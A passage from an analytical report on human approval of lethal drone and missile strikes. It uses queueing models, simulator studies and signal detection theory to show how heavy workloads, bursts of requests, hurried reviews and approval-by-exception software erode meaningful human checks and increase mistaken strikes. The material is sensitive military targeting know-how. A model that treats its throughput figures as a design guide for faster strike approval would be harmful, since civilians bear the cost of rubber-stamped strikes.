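The percentages depend only on utilization and on how many reviews fit into the window, so they also apply to slower reviews with proportionally longer windows. The earlier five-drone example, with four-minute reviews and a ten-minute window, has the same ratio of window to review. At its utilization of two thirds, a quarter of the requests would be late even if every review took exactly four minutes. The mid-length review, at 21 minutes, would not fit into a five-minute window at all.

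### Requests that expire

The calculation so far assumes that the approver finishes every review, even when the target has already gone. This wastes more time as the queue gets busier. If every review takes the same amount of time, the number of requests answered in time peaks at about 15 an hour, when roughly 20 arrive per hour. When 27 arrive per hour, it falls to eight or nine. An approver who dropped requests once the target had gone would answer more requests in time.

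Military analysts worked on this problem long before drones. Barrer's *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (1957) models customers who leave if they are not served within a fixed time. His military example, quoted in Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012), is an attacking aircraft that is available for "service" by anti-aircraft weapons only while it is in range. His companion paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (1957), distinguishes customers who stay once service has begun from those who leave when their time is up, even during service. A truck that drives into a tunnel halfway through a review is in the second group.

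Bocquet's formulas cover that case. If the approver abandons each request as soon as it expires, the share of requests that miss their deadline with seven drones falls from 29 to 17 percent for fixed review times, and from 47 to 21 percent for exponentially distributed ones. The request rate that keeps misses to one in ten rises only from 15 to 17 an hour for fixed times, and from 2.4 to 3.8 an hour for exponential ones. Dropping expired requests is worth doing, but the limit remains far below thirty.

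It helps much less with all twenty drones in the air. The approver takes requests in order, and a request has usually waited so long by its turn that it expires during review. With fixed reviews, the approver completes only 19 percent of the sixty requests, fewer than twelve an hour, despite working without a break. Bocquet calls this a "dumb server" model, since a sensible person would stop taking requests in order.

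If the approver instead skips every request they can no longer finish in time, they complete 49 percent, or 29 an hour, which is close to the most one person can handle. The other 31 requests get no review.

To skip the right requests, however, the approver has to know how long each target will remain available and how long its review will take. *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)* (Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky, 2003) more realistically assumes that nobody knows the deadline, since the estimate from the fix step may be wrong.

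Contrary to the earlier results, variation in review time can also help. With twenty drones, an approver who works strictly in order and drops requests as they expire completes 48 percent of them when review times are exponentially distributed, compared with 19 percent when they are fixed. Bocquet explains that many requests in this model need almost no time, and doubts that this is realistic unless the server automatically dismisses many of them as irrelevant. Quickly refusing obvious false alarms could legitimately produce such short reviews, but quickly approving requests without checking the target would raise the completion rate just as much.

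### Which request to review next

Reviewing urgent requests first shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for the others, but it does not give the approver more time. Suppose that seven of the 21 requests an hour concern launchers that may be about to fire, and that the approver always takes those first, without interrupting a review already under way. If every review takes the same amount of time, the urgent requests wait 0.9 minutes on average and the other fourteen wait 3.0. The average over all 21 is still 2.3 minutes.

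A person or software has to decide which requests are urgent before the approver has looked at them. If software ranks them, a valid request with a low rank may expire unseen, and the approver will not know that the ranking was wrong. Choosing requests at random avoids ranking them but serves slightly fewer than taking them in order of arrival, according to Bocquet's summary of Barrer's comparison.

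Gaver and colleagues suggest choosing the waiting target most likely to remain available long enough, and weighing extra time on the current target against the risk of losing others. *Dynamic policies for uncertain time-critical tasking problems* (Glazebrook and Punton, 2008) addresses the same question. A busy approver does not necessarily do better by spending less time on each target. Shortening the time did not improve the result in any of the six cases Gaver and colleagues simulated, although one version of their formula recommends it. When targets arrive ten times as often, that version cuts the time per target from 0.78 units to 0.47. In their simulation of the busier case, this cut produced a 65 percent success rate, compared with 74 percent when spending 0.80 units per target.

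Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They assume that the chance of a correct decision stays low until some critical time and then rises steeply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10 percent after one minute and 80 percent after two. An approver with sixty requests and an hour gets six right by spending a minute on each, but 24 right by spending two minutes on each of thirty and ignoring the rest. As the penalty for delay rises, the best time per task falls at first, but past a certain point the best policy is to drop the task.

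The model rewards correct decisions but doesn't penalize wrong ones, so it is poorly suited to assessing the harm of a mistaken strike. Adding a penalty would presumably strengthen the case against rushing, as long as an unanswered request cannot lead to a strike automatically.

### Bursts and changes of scene

Assuming that requests arrive at random is optimistic for a swarm. If six drones fly over a vehicle park together, they may all send a request within seconds. The approver finishes the first review after two minutes and the second after four. The third would take until the sixth minute, after the window has closed, so four of the six requests are lost. This happens even if the approver is busy for only 5 percent of the day. In a burst, the number of approvals is at most the window divided by the review time, rounded down.

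Repeated bursts cause even more delay. Suppose the seven drones still send 21 requests an hour, but in groups of three that arrive at random times. Utilization is still 70 percent and every review still takes two minutes, but the average wait rises from 2.3 minutes to nine. If the approver finishes every review, three quarters of the requests are late instead of 29 percent. The last request in each group, a third of the total, would be late even if groups rarely arrived.

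Kingman's formula gives a more general estimate. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes it as a simple change to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. It replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregularly requests arrive, which is the variance of the gaps between them divided by the square of the average gap. This measure is 1 for random arrivals and higher for bunched ones. The formula is approximate and works best in a heavily loaded queue. It estimates the average wait, not the share of requests that miss the window. For a single large burst, counting how many reviews fit into the window is more useful.

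Some requests in a burst may be duplicates, sent because two drones saw the same object. Software that merges these requests would save the approver time, but if it merges two similar vans into one target, the approver may never learn that there were two.

Moving between scenes also takes time. After reviewing a truck on a coastal road, the approver has to work out where the next camera is, which way it is pointing and what its drone has been following. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, treat this reorientation as a separate source of delay, alongside queues and lost awareness of the situation. If reorienting takes thirty seconds, each request occupies the approver for two and a half minutes, and the ceiling drops from 30 requests an hour to 24. With seven drones and fixed times, utilization rises from 70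 to 88 percent, and the late share rises from 29 to 70 percent. Keeping misses to one in ten now allows about nine requests an hour instead of 15, which means three drones instead of five.

An approver might switch between requests faster when a burst comes from one place, because the scene is already familiar, but not when six requests come from six different valleys. A useful estimate of review time therefore starts when the approver leaves the previous request, not when the new picture finishes loading.

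### When software speeds up only the first part of the work

Software that assembles requests faster doesn't shorten the queue unless it also reduces the approver's work. Bartolucci and Vivo describe this problem in offices that adopt generative AI, where the slowest stage moves from writing to checking. Programmers, for example, produce code more quickly, but senior engineers still have to review it and later repair what they missed.

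AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the queue. In one example, doing a task by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15 percent of cases an error escapes and returns as additional work, often a lot of it. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet for a team that receives one task every two hours, a queueing formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI, against 33 without. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because the manual team is then close enough to overload that the saving in average time matters more than the added variation. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in real offices.

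The same thing can happen to the approver with seven drones. Suppose that software cuts nine out of ten reviews from two minutes to one, but the tenth takes eight minutes because the request contains inconsistent information. The average review falls to 1.7 minutes, yet the average wait rises from 2.3 minutes to 3.2. The eight-minute reviews also always miss the five-minute window, and those requests may be the ones that most need a person. If the software also finds more candidates and each drone sends four requests an hour instead of three, the average wait exceeds eight minutes.

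Requests can also return to the approver. A commander may want a second strike because the first missed, or the approver may hold a request until another image comes in. If each review has a one-in-five chance of leading to another, 21 new requests an hour become about 26 reviews, and the approver's utilization rises from 70 to 88 percent.

A mistaken strike, however, usually creates no further work for the approver. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look misleadingly cheap if the consequences of its errors fall on people outside the measured workflow. Those people are customers or auditors in their office example, and in targeting they would be the people in a car struck by mistake. The approver's queue would then be shorter than if the approver had taken the time to notice the error.

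### When the approver changes pace

In all of these formulas, review time depends only on the task, not on how many other requests are waiting. But approvers can see the queue, and most will probably hurry when it grows. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that hurrying can even be rational. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who takes those delays into account will check only the drafts that look riskiest. In one of their calculations, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer raises the level of suspected error that triggers a check from 11 to 33 percent, and so lets more work through even though a greater share of it is dangerous. This is a prediction from a model, which they did not test on reviewers.

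Saephan and Sadler's radio data offer weak evidence that pilots hurry when they handle more aircraft. Calls averaged 13.6 seconds for pilots with twelve aircraft and 14.6 seconds for pilots with four. Departure calls were a sixth shorter. Pilots can cut little from a scripted exchange with an air traffic controller, but an approver could cut much more from the time spent looking at a target.

Other models assume that overload slows people down. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) cites work by Savla and Frazzoli in which operators under high workload complete tasks slowly. Its own model describes operators of several drones who start ignoring requests when too many have arrived recently. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, notes that people's efficiency varies with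 arousal and fatigue. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) assumes that service time changes direction once as the operator's cognitive state changes, so more load may shorten service time up to a point and lengthen it beyond that, or the reverse. These assumptions need not conflict, since an approver might speed up during a ten-minute burst of requests and slow down after six hours of such bursts.

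The formulas also leave out breaks, radio calls and other duties, and they describe a steady state that a short battle may never reach. They are still useful for testing a claimed approval rate, because they show how short the reviews must have been to keep up with requests arriving at a given rate.

To handle sixty requests an hour from twenty drones at 70 percent utilization, near the top of the range recommended in research on pilots of several drones, the approver has to average 42 seconds per review. If every review takes exactly that long and requests arrive at random, only about 1 percent miss the five-minute window. The approver with seven drones, who took two minutes per request, answered 29 percent of them too late. By the measures of queueing theory, the approver with twenty drones does far better, but those measures do not count how many of the faster approver's decisions are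 wrong.

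## Experiments with one operator and several weapons

In a queueing formula, the approver starts on the next request as soon as the last one is finished, but people in simulators often start later because they lose track of a vehicle, get absorbed in something less urgent, or need time to work out what has gone wrong. In the 2000s, several American research teams measured these delays by putting one person in charge of several simulated weapons.

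### Four aircraft and three kinds of waiting

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), the journal version of their work on reorientation delays, describes an experiment in which each participant had four simulated aircraft and a list of air-defence targets to destroy. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. Participants rerouted them around new threats, answered questions from a simulated superior and, in most versions of the software, armed and fired the weapons. They could arm an aircraft only while it was directly over its target during a set window, and could fire only if it was armed, at the correct target and on schedule.

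The software came in four versions. The manual version listed the schedule in a table, and the passive version drew it as a coloured timeline. The active version also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested attack times to move. The "superactive" version armed and fired by itself when the simulated rules of engagement allowed it, unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. The researchers call this management by exception, or approval by exception. In the other three versions, participants gave the order to fire themselves, so they were not strictly answering requests.

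Only twelve people took part, three for each version. Nine were officer trainees or serving officers, nine had some piloting experience, and none had operated drones on real missions. After up to two hours of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

Cummings and Mitchell divided the time an aircraft spent waiting for its operator into three parts. Interaction wait runs from when the operator selects an aircraft that needs help until the operator sends it a solution. Queue wait is the time an aircraft needing help waits while the operator is busy with another. The third part, which they attribute to lost situation awareness, is the time an aircraft needs help and the operator is free but hasn't noticed.

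Waiting time averaged 82 seconds for interaction, 35 seconds for queueing and 264 seconds for unnoticed problems. These seem to be session totals, since their proportions roughly match those Cummings and Mitchell report for whole sessions. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire, leaving an aircraft circling over its target, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

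Utilization measures only how long the operator is busy, so it does not capture this kind of delay. The operator was idle while the problem went unnoticed, and those minutes would count as spare capacity.

### From waiting times to a number of vehicles

Researchers on ground robots had already proposed a simple estimate of how many vehicles one person can control, called fan-out:

vehicles per operator = time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator + 1

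If a drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can control six. This assumes that the person is busy every minute and that no drone ever needs help early or goes unnoticed. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added to the attention time the time a drone waits in the queue and the time it waits before the operator notices it needs help. If these waits total three minutes, one person can control only three drones.

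With the waits measured in the busier session, the predicted number of vehicles fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The smallest drop was with approval by exception. It relieved participants of arming and firing, but they still had to notice when a route or a target had changed.

These percentages were calculated from measured times using a formula. Every participant had four aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether people could manage six or would fail with three. Each version had three participants, so the differences between versions are also uncertain.

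Participants with the active version, which gave the most advice, scored worst in the busier session. They kept asking to postpone attacks to smooth out future busy periods and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. Under pressure, they treated a conflict predicted fifteen minutes ahead as just as likely as one predicted five minutes ahead. A display that forecasts the approver's next burst of requests could cause the same problem.

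### Strikes on targets that had been withdrawn

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, also counted strikes on the wrong targets in this experiment. Participants occasionally received a chat message saying that a target was no longer on the list. A participant who missed or forgot the message could still destroy the target. In this report's terms, the request was valid when staff planned the mission but became invalid before release.

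Participants wrongly destroyed one target in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. Each person could make this mistake up to two times in the quieter session and three times in the busier one. If all twelve participants had faced every chance, the error rates would be about 4 and 19 percent, but the true number of chances depended on where they sent their aircraft. The difference between sessions was statistically significant.

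It is less clear whether approval by exception made these mistakes more common. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, say that it gave the best results on several measures but also more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. Manual control also produced more wrong strikes than the passive and active versions. The statistical test in the paper on scheduling found no significant difference between the four versions, but eight mistakes among twelve people are too few to settle the question.

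Participants using approval by exception seemed to understand the current situation best when asked about it, perhaps because they had more time to watch the screen. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that these participants were content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated list, and conclude that approval by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it raises overall performance.

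Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One participant concentrated on two of the four aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets, flew an aircraft through a threat area and left one circling for almost five minutes before noticing. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which an approver does better by skipping some requests. Under approval by exception, however, a drone still fires if the operator neglects it.

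### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy can fire at targets on land about 1,000 miles away. Earlier versions could not change course after launch, but the Navy wanted controllers to be able to redirect newer ones in flight. In 2015, the manufacturer announced a Navy test in which a missile took a reconnaissance photograph and then changed course to a new target on command, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015).

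Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, broke the controller's decision into steps. When a new target appears, someone has to find the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead, consider what would happen to those missiles' original targets, and choose one. The Navy expected up to 128 missiles in a single strike, so Cummings and Guerlain wanted software to do the search. They were more cautious about automating the choice because, for example, a controller might know from an intelligence agency that another target was about to appear, and the software would not take that into account.

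Sixty-four engineering students did a paper exercise to test computer advice. Some of them saw suggested solutions marked on a printed table of missiles. More automation did not necessarily improve the students' performance, and the designers kept automation of the final choice to a minimum.

The pair then tested 42 Navy personnel on a two-screen simulator with 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), which compares such studies, therefore lists 12 missiles as the most that one operator controlled effectively. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

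The missiles flew themselves, so a participant with twelve of them had to make a decision only when a target appeared or orders changed, rather than give twelve approvals at once. Participants also did not have to identify the new target. The number of missiles mattered partly because each one added an option to compare, whereas an approver's work grows with the number of targets to check.

### What being busy 70 percent of the time means for approvals

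In the Tomahawk experiment, performance fell significantly once participants were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite two other studies with the same result. A limit on utilization is easier to apply to other tasks than a limit on the number of missiles, although nobody in these experiments was verifying that a target was lawful.

With the review times assumed earlier, an approver who is busy 70 percent of the time can take about ten easy requests an hour, at four minutes each. The same approver can take only two mid-length requests an hour, at 21 minutes each, or four if software prepares the request and cuts the review to ten minutes. A hard case that needs ninety minutes of review takes up more than two hours of the shift at the same 70 percent workload.

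Even under 70 percent, requests that arrive in bunches can be answered too late. The simulator studies suggest that people also perform worse when they have too little slack. A planner therefore has to check both limits and use the lower one.

Other duties also count towards the 70 percent, and people do not always put them last. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes how participants using the Tomahawk simulator handled questions sent by chat, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. Instructors had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and chat last, but many answered every question before turning to an urgent target.

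Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert that a missile needed redirecting. Chatty participants tended to have lower overall scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. She had not planned the analysis and calls it exploratory. Participants who were already struggling may have turned to chat because its questions were easier.

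Cummings used participants' answers to questions in the chat box to test their awareness, and found no significant difference between low and high workload. She suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, or that chat itself may have made some participants lose track of events. This distraction is hard to remove for an approver, because a chat message may also be how they learn that a target has been withdrawn.

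### Authorizing attacks by search munitions

A US Air Force study, *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009), comes closer to timing approvals. It asked twelve men who worked at an air base to find targets and authorize attacks by 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions, small flying weapons that search an area before they strike. They compared what they saw with still pictures on a poster beside the laptop. In half the trials they assigned and directed each munition themselves, and in the other half software coordinated the attack.

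The table gives the average time from selecting the first target to authorizing or cancelling the attack, presumably in seconds. The time per munition is that average divided by the number of munitions.

| Munitions | Manual control, total | Manual control, per munition | Coordinating software, total | Coordinating software, per munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 9.9 | 22 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 61 | 7.7 | 36 | 4.5 |
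| 16 | 105 | 6.6 | 70 | 4.4 |

Even under manual control, participants spent less than seven seconds per munition when they had sixteen to control. They still hit nearly all the targets and rated their confidence in their decisions at 4.75 out of 5 on average. They reported a much higher workload under manual control, especially with sixteen munitions.

At these speeds one person could authorize hundreds of attacks an hour, but the task measured only how fast people can match pictures and assign weapons, which is a small part of a considered approval. Nothing in it corresponded to checking for civilians or estimating damage. The targets were also evidently easy to recognize. Participants attacked something they shouldn't have only twice in 648 trials, if everyone completed all of them, and the researchers could not analyse so few errors.

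### One strike, several tasks

Counting only the final approval would also understate the operator's work in a naval simulation by DiVita, Morris and Rodas, of a US Navy research centre. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes the simulation, in which one operator defends an oil platform with unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. The operator sends a boat to look at each unknown contact. When the boat arrives, the operator opens a picture and decides whether the contact is a friend or an enemy. If it is an enemy, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle to it and orders the attack when the vehicle arrives.

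The researchers model this as a network of queues, in which people, software and vehicles pass tasks to one another and some tasks return to an earlier stage. They do not report how well people performed. Each contact gives the operator two tasks, and each enemy adds two more. If ten contacts appear in an hour and five are enemies, the operator has thirty tasks but orders only five attacks. Steering vehicles away from hazards adds further work.

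The delay between the picture and the attack also matters. The operator identifies the contact before sending the underwater vehicle, and a flashing icon on the map later signals when to attack. If nobody looks at the contact again, the final approval relies on an identification made before the vehicle set out.

### What carries over to approving lethal strikes

The causes of delay probably apply to weapon approval better than the vehicle counts. Approvers also have to handle complex problems one at a time, and chat and route changes would compete for their attention. Unnoticed problems might cause less delay, because a request can appear on the screen with an alarm. Participants in the four-aircraft experiment often had to remember that it was time to fire. An alarm would not help if the software missed a change, such as a van leaving the building where the drone had last detected it.

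The number of vehicles one operator can control depends heavily on which tasks are automated. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues list limits of twelve Tomahawks, eight search munitions and about five combat aircraft, all from simulations. The higher figures come from weapons that navigated entirely on their own, so operators only set high-level goals. Most of the studies also lacked a common measure of success and relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable. The number of drones one person can "control" is therefore a poor guide to how many strikes that person can check.

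Participants in these experiments had little training, worked for short periods, and knew that no lives were at stake. Real approvers know their equipment better but may sit at a screen for a whole shift. The prospect of killing someone could make them more careful, or the stress could make them perform worse. Simulator results can't show which effect is larger.

The tests also gave people few reasons to refuse. In the four-aircraft experiment, participants earned points for destroying the right targets and lost points for destroying the wrong ones, and the best performer won $50. But only two or three targets per session became wrong. The Tomahawk score combined the speed of a decision with how correctly the participant handled the missiles, and participants did not need to question whether the target was lawful.

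The comparison by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues includes an experiment, presented by Dunlap in 2006, in which unmanned combat aircraft proposed targets and routes. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. The proposals were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. At higher levels of automation, operators destroyed more objects that were not targets. The team had tested up to eight aircraft per operator but limited its final design to four.

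## How accuracy changes as requests come faster

The operators in the 2006 experiment came to accept proposals automatically and may have stopped examining them. But an approver who examines every request can leave almost the same record of decisions if the evidence is weak and most requests are valid. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence, helps show when this happens and how much hurrying contributes to it.

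### Catches, misses and wrong refusals

In this theory, the signal is whatever a person is trying to detect. For an approver, it is an invalid request, one of the few that should not go ahead. Refusing an invalid request is a catch, and approving one is a miss. Refusing a valid request is a wrong refusal, which psychologists call a false alarm.

The theory treats the approver as giving each request a score for how suspicious it looks. Invalid requests tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, since a trailer loaded with irrigation pipes can look like a rocket launcher from some angles. The simplest version of the theory assumes two bell curves of equal width, one for valid requests and one for invalid ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the approver's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the approver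 can only guess. If it is 1, a random invalid request looks more suspicious than a random valid one about three times in four, and if it is 2, more than nine times in ten.

The criterion is the score above which the approver refuses. A lower criterion catches more invalid requests but also turns away more valid ones. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, stress that being more or less suspicious does not remove this trade-off. To reduce both errors at once, the approver needs a higher d′, which requires better evidence, more skill or more time.

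Researchers can calculate d′ from an approver's record if they know which requests were invalid. The formula, given in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, is

d′ = z(share of invalid requests caught) − z(share of valid requests refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre. An approver who catches 46 percent of invalid requests and refuses 1.8 percent of valid ones scores −0.1 minus −2.1, or 2. An ordinary log of approvals and refusals doesn't contain the information needed for this.

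### Where the approver should draw the line

Lynn and colleagues calculate the average payoff of a criterion by multiplying the value of each of the four outcomes by its probability and adding the results. With two equal bell curves and the valid one centred on zero, the criterion with the highest payoff is

best criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × R ÷ M] ÷ d′

p is the share of requests that are invalid, R the penalty for a wrong refusal, M the penalty for a miss, and ln the natural logarithm. The first term puts the criterion halfway between the two curves. The second raises it when invalid requests are rare or R is large, and lowers it when M is large.

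If 10 percent of requests are invalid and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the expression in square brackets is 9 and its logarithm is 2.2. For an approver with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is then 2.1. With that criterion, the approver catches about 46 percent of invalid requests and wrongly refuses 1.8 percent of valid ones.

With a d′ of 1, the best criterion rises to 2.7. The approver now catches only about 4.5 percent of invalid requests and refuses fewer than eight in a thousand requests overall. Weak evidence can hardly ever outweigh nine-to-one odds that a request is valid, so the best policy is to approve almost everything. Reviewing a thousand requests produces about 99 errors, compared with 100 if the approver approved them all unseen.

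If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, that weighting cancels the nine-to-one odds that a request is valid, and the best criterion for the approver with a d′ of 1 falls to 0.5. This approver should catch about 69 percent of invalid requests and wrongly refuse about 31 percent of valid ones. Out of a thousand requests, the approver would refuse 347 and be wrong about 278 of them. A commander who wants approvers to take misses this seriously must accept about four wrong refusals for every catch, unless the approvers get better evidence.

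Near-total approval can therefore be a rational response to weak evidence and a low stated weight on errors, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that an approver is careless. But "rational" means only that the policy minimizes errors as somebody has weighted them. If both kinds of error are weighted equally and d′ is 1, the approver says yes to 99.7 percent of valid requests and 95.5 percent of invalid ones. The answer hardly depends on whether the request is valid, so it is rubber-stamping however hard the approver tries. The legal duty to verify a target is also no weaker when most other requests are valid.

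Real approvers probably won't follow the formula closely. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs that researchers set. But *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how a monkey's criterion shifts towards the answer that earns the larger reward. An approver who hears about every launcher that escaped, but seldom about a mistaken strike, may learn to weigh the two errors differently from the written rules.

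### What a shorter review does to sensitivity

So far d′ has been fixed, but an approver who spends less time on a request has less evidence about it. If d′ grows with the square root of review time, quadrupling the time doubles d′. An approver who reaches a d′ of 2 after two minutes (an invented starting value) would then reach only 1 after 30 seconds.

In every row of the table, 10 percent of requests are invalid, and the approver is busy for the whole hour and uses the best criterion.

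| Review time | Requests per hour | d′ | Invalid requests caught, equal costs | Invalid approvals per hour, equal costs | Invalid requests caught, misses cost nine times as much | Invalid approvals per hour, misses cost nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 | 2.8 | 74% | 0.4 | 92% | 0.1 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 2.0 | 46% | 1.6 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 1.4 | 20% | 4.8 | 76% | 1.4 |
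| 30 seconds | 120 | 1.0 | 4.5% | 11.5 | 69% | 3.7 |
| 15 seconds | 240 | 0.7 | 0.3% | 23.9 | 64% | 8.7 |

If wrongly approving a request and wrongly refusing one count as equally bad, cutting the time per request from two minutes to 30 seconds raises invalid approvals from about 1.6 an hour to 11.5. Part of the increase comes from answering four times as many requests. If sensitivity (d′), the operator's ability to tell valid requests from invalid ones, had stayed at 2, invalid approvals would have risen to 6.5 an hour. The other five come from the loss of sensitivity.

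A more suspicious approver approves fewer invalid requests but refuses more valid ones. If approving an invalid request is treated as nine times as bad as refusing a valid one, an approver who spends 30 seconds on each request wrongly refuses 33 valid requests an hour and still approves more than seven times as many invalid ones as an approver who spends two minutes.

The same calculation applies to the approver with twenty drones, who kept up with sixty requests an hour by spending 42 seconds on each. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, that approver would catch about 10 percent of invalid requests and approve the other 5.4 an hour. The approver with seven drones, who spent two minutes on each request and answered 29 percent of them too late, would approve 1.1 invalid requests an hour. Late approvals may do no harm if the target has already gone, so 1.1 is probably too high.

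### How far to trust the square-root rule

The rule follows from the drift-diffusion model, a widely used model of decision-making. In the version that Srivastava and colleagues use, evidence builds up at a steady rate while random noise pushes it back and forth. After time t, the steady part has grown in proportion to t but the noise only in proportion to √t, so the ratio between them grows with √t. Similarly, polling four times as many people halves a poll's margin of error.

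This holds only if each additional second provides new evidence of the same quality. An approver who has already seen everything on the screen learns nothing by looking longer, and in Kabul hours of extra watching apparently did not provide such evidence.

Srivastava and colleagues also describe an older formula, Pew's model, that allows for such a limit:

chance of a correct answer = p₀ ÷ (1 + e^(−(at − b)))

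The constants a and b determine how fast accuracy rises and when the rise begins. The constant p₀ is the highest accuracy the person can reach, so if p₀ is 0.8, they get one case in five wrong even with unlimited time. Pew's model and the drift-diffusion model both produce an S-shaped curve of accuracy against time, but they differ for long reviews. d′ grows without limit as review time increases under the square-root rule.

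Laboratory studies support the general direction of the effect more strongly than they support this particular curve. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) reviews experiments in which researchers told participants to favour either speed or accuracy. Participants changed how much evidence they collected before answering, and computer models of their behaviour captured the change. Most of this research concerns simple perceptual choices, such as judging a noisy image. These differ greatly from a two-minute check of maps, video and intercepted signals, so the findings may not apply there.

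*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) distinguishes free response, in which operators choose when to answer, from interrogation, in which they must answer by a deadline with whatever evidence they have. An approver with a short engagement window is in the second situation. Approvers working at their own pace could spend ten seconds on an obvious launcher and five minutes on a doubtful van, which uses the same total time better than a fixed 30 seconds per request.

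The closest military evidence comes from research on combat identification, which means telling enemies from friends and neutral people in battle. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes a Canadian defence project that modelled this as a gradual accumulation of information up to a threshold. The project's experiments "generally supported" the model as a framework. This is some reason to think soldiers' judgements build up over time, but it doesn't establish that d′ grows with the square root of time.

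The main conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact curve. Suppose the approver spends the first 15 seconds of every review working out where the camera is pointing and learns nothing about the target. A 30-second review then leaves only 15 useful seconds, d′ falls to about 0.8, and invalid approvals reach 11.9 an hour. If most of the useful evidence instead arrives early, d′ falls only to 1.5 and invalid approvals reach 9.2 an hour. Even if hurrying didn't reduce sensitivity, there would be 6.5 an hour, four times as many as for the two-minute approver, because there are more requests.

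### Dividing an hour among too many requests

When 120 requests arrive in an hour, the approver can give each one 30 seconds, or give thirty of them two minutes each and ignore the rest. If the benefit of review time follows an S-shaped curve, ignoring some requests can be better, as in the earlier example with sixty requests. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, for identical tasks and a fixed total time, the requests that are reviewed should get equal time. The approver should review however many requests give the largest total benefit, which is the number reviewed multiplied by the benefit from each. If the benefit instead rises fastest at the start, every request should get an equal share of the time.

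Under approval by exception, the ninety ignored requests go ahead unexamined. If both kinds of error count equally, the approver who spreads the hour across all the requests catches about 0.5 invalid ones, and the approver who concentrates on thirty catches 1.4. Each wrongly refuses less than one valid request. Examining every request briefly prevents fewer errors than examining a quarter of them properly, because a quick look provides so little information that it changes almost no decisions.

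If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the result reverses. The approver who looks at everything catches 8.3 invalid requests instead of 2.5, but also refuses 33 valid ones instead of four. Weak evidence is useful to a suspicious approver because it can be enough to justify a refusal.

Under approval by consent, ignored requests lapse, so an approver who hurries allows more valid strikes. If each valid strike counts as a gain of one and each mistaken strike as some larger loss, hurrying is better until a mistaken strike counts as much as about 25 valid ones. At that point, the hurried approver should refuse 70 percent of valid requests, and a slower approver who ignores ninety requests does equally well. If a mistaken strike counts as much as fifty valid ones, the slower approver does much better. The exact break-even point depends on the invented sensitivity, but the calculation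 shows why a commander under pressure might sincerely prefer fast approvals, and how much that preference depends on the value given to the people a mistaken strike would kill.

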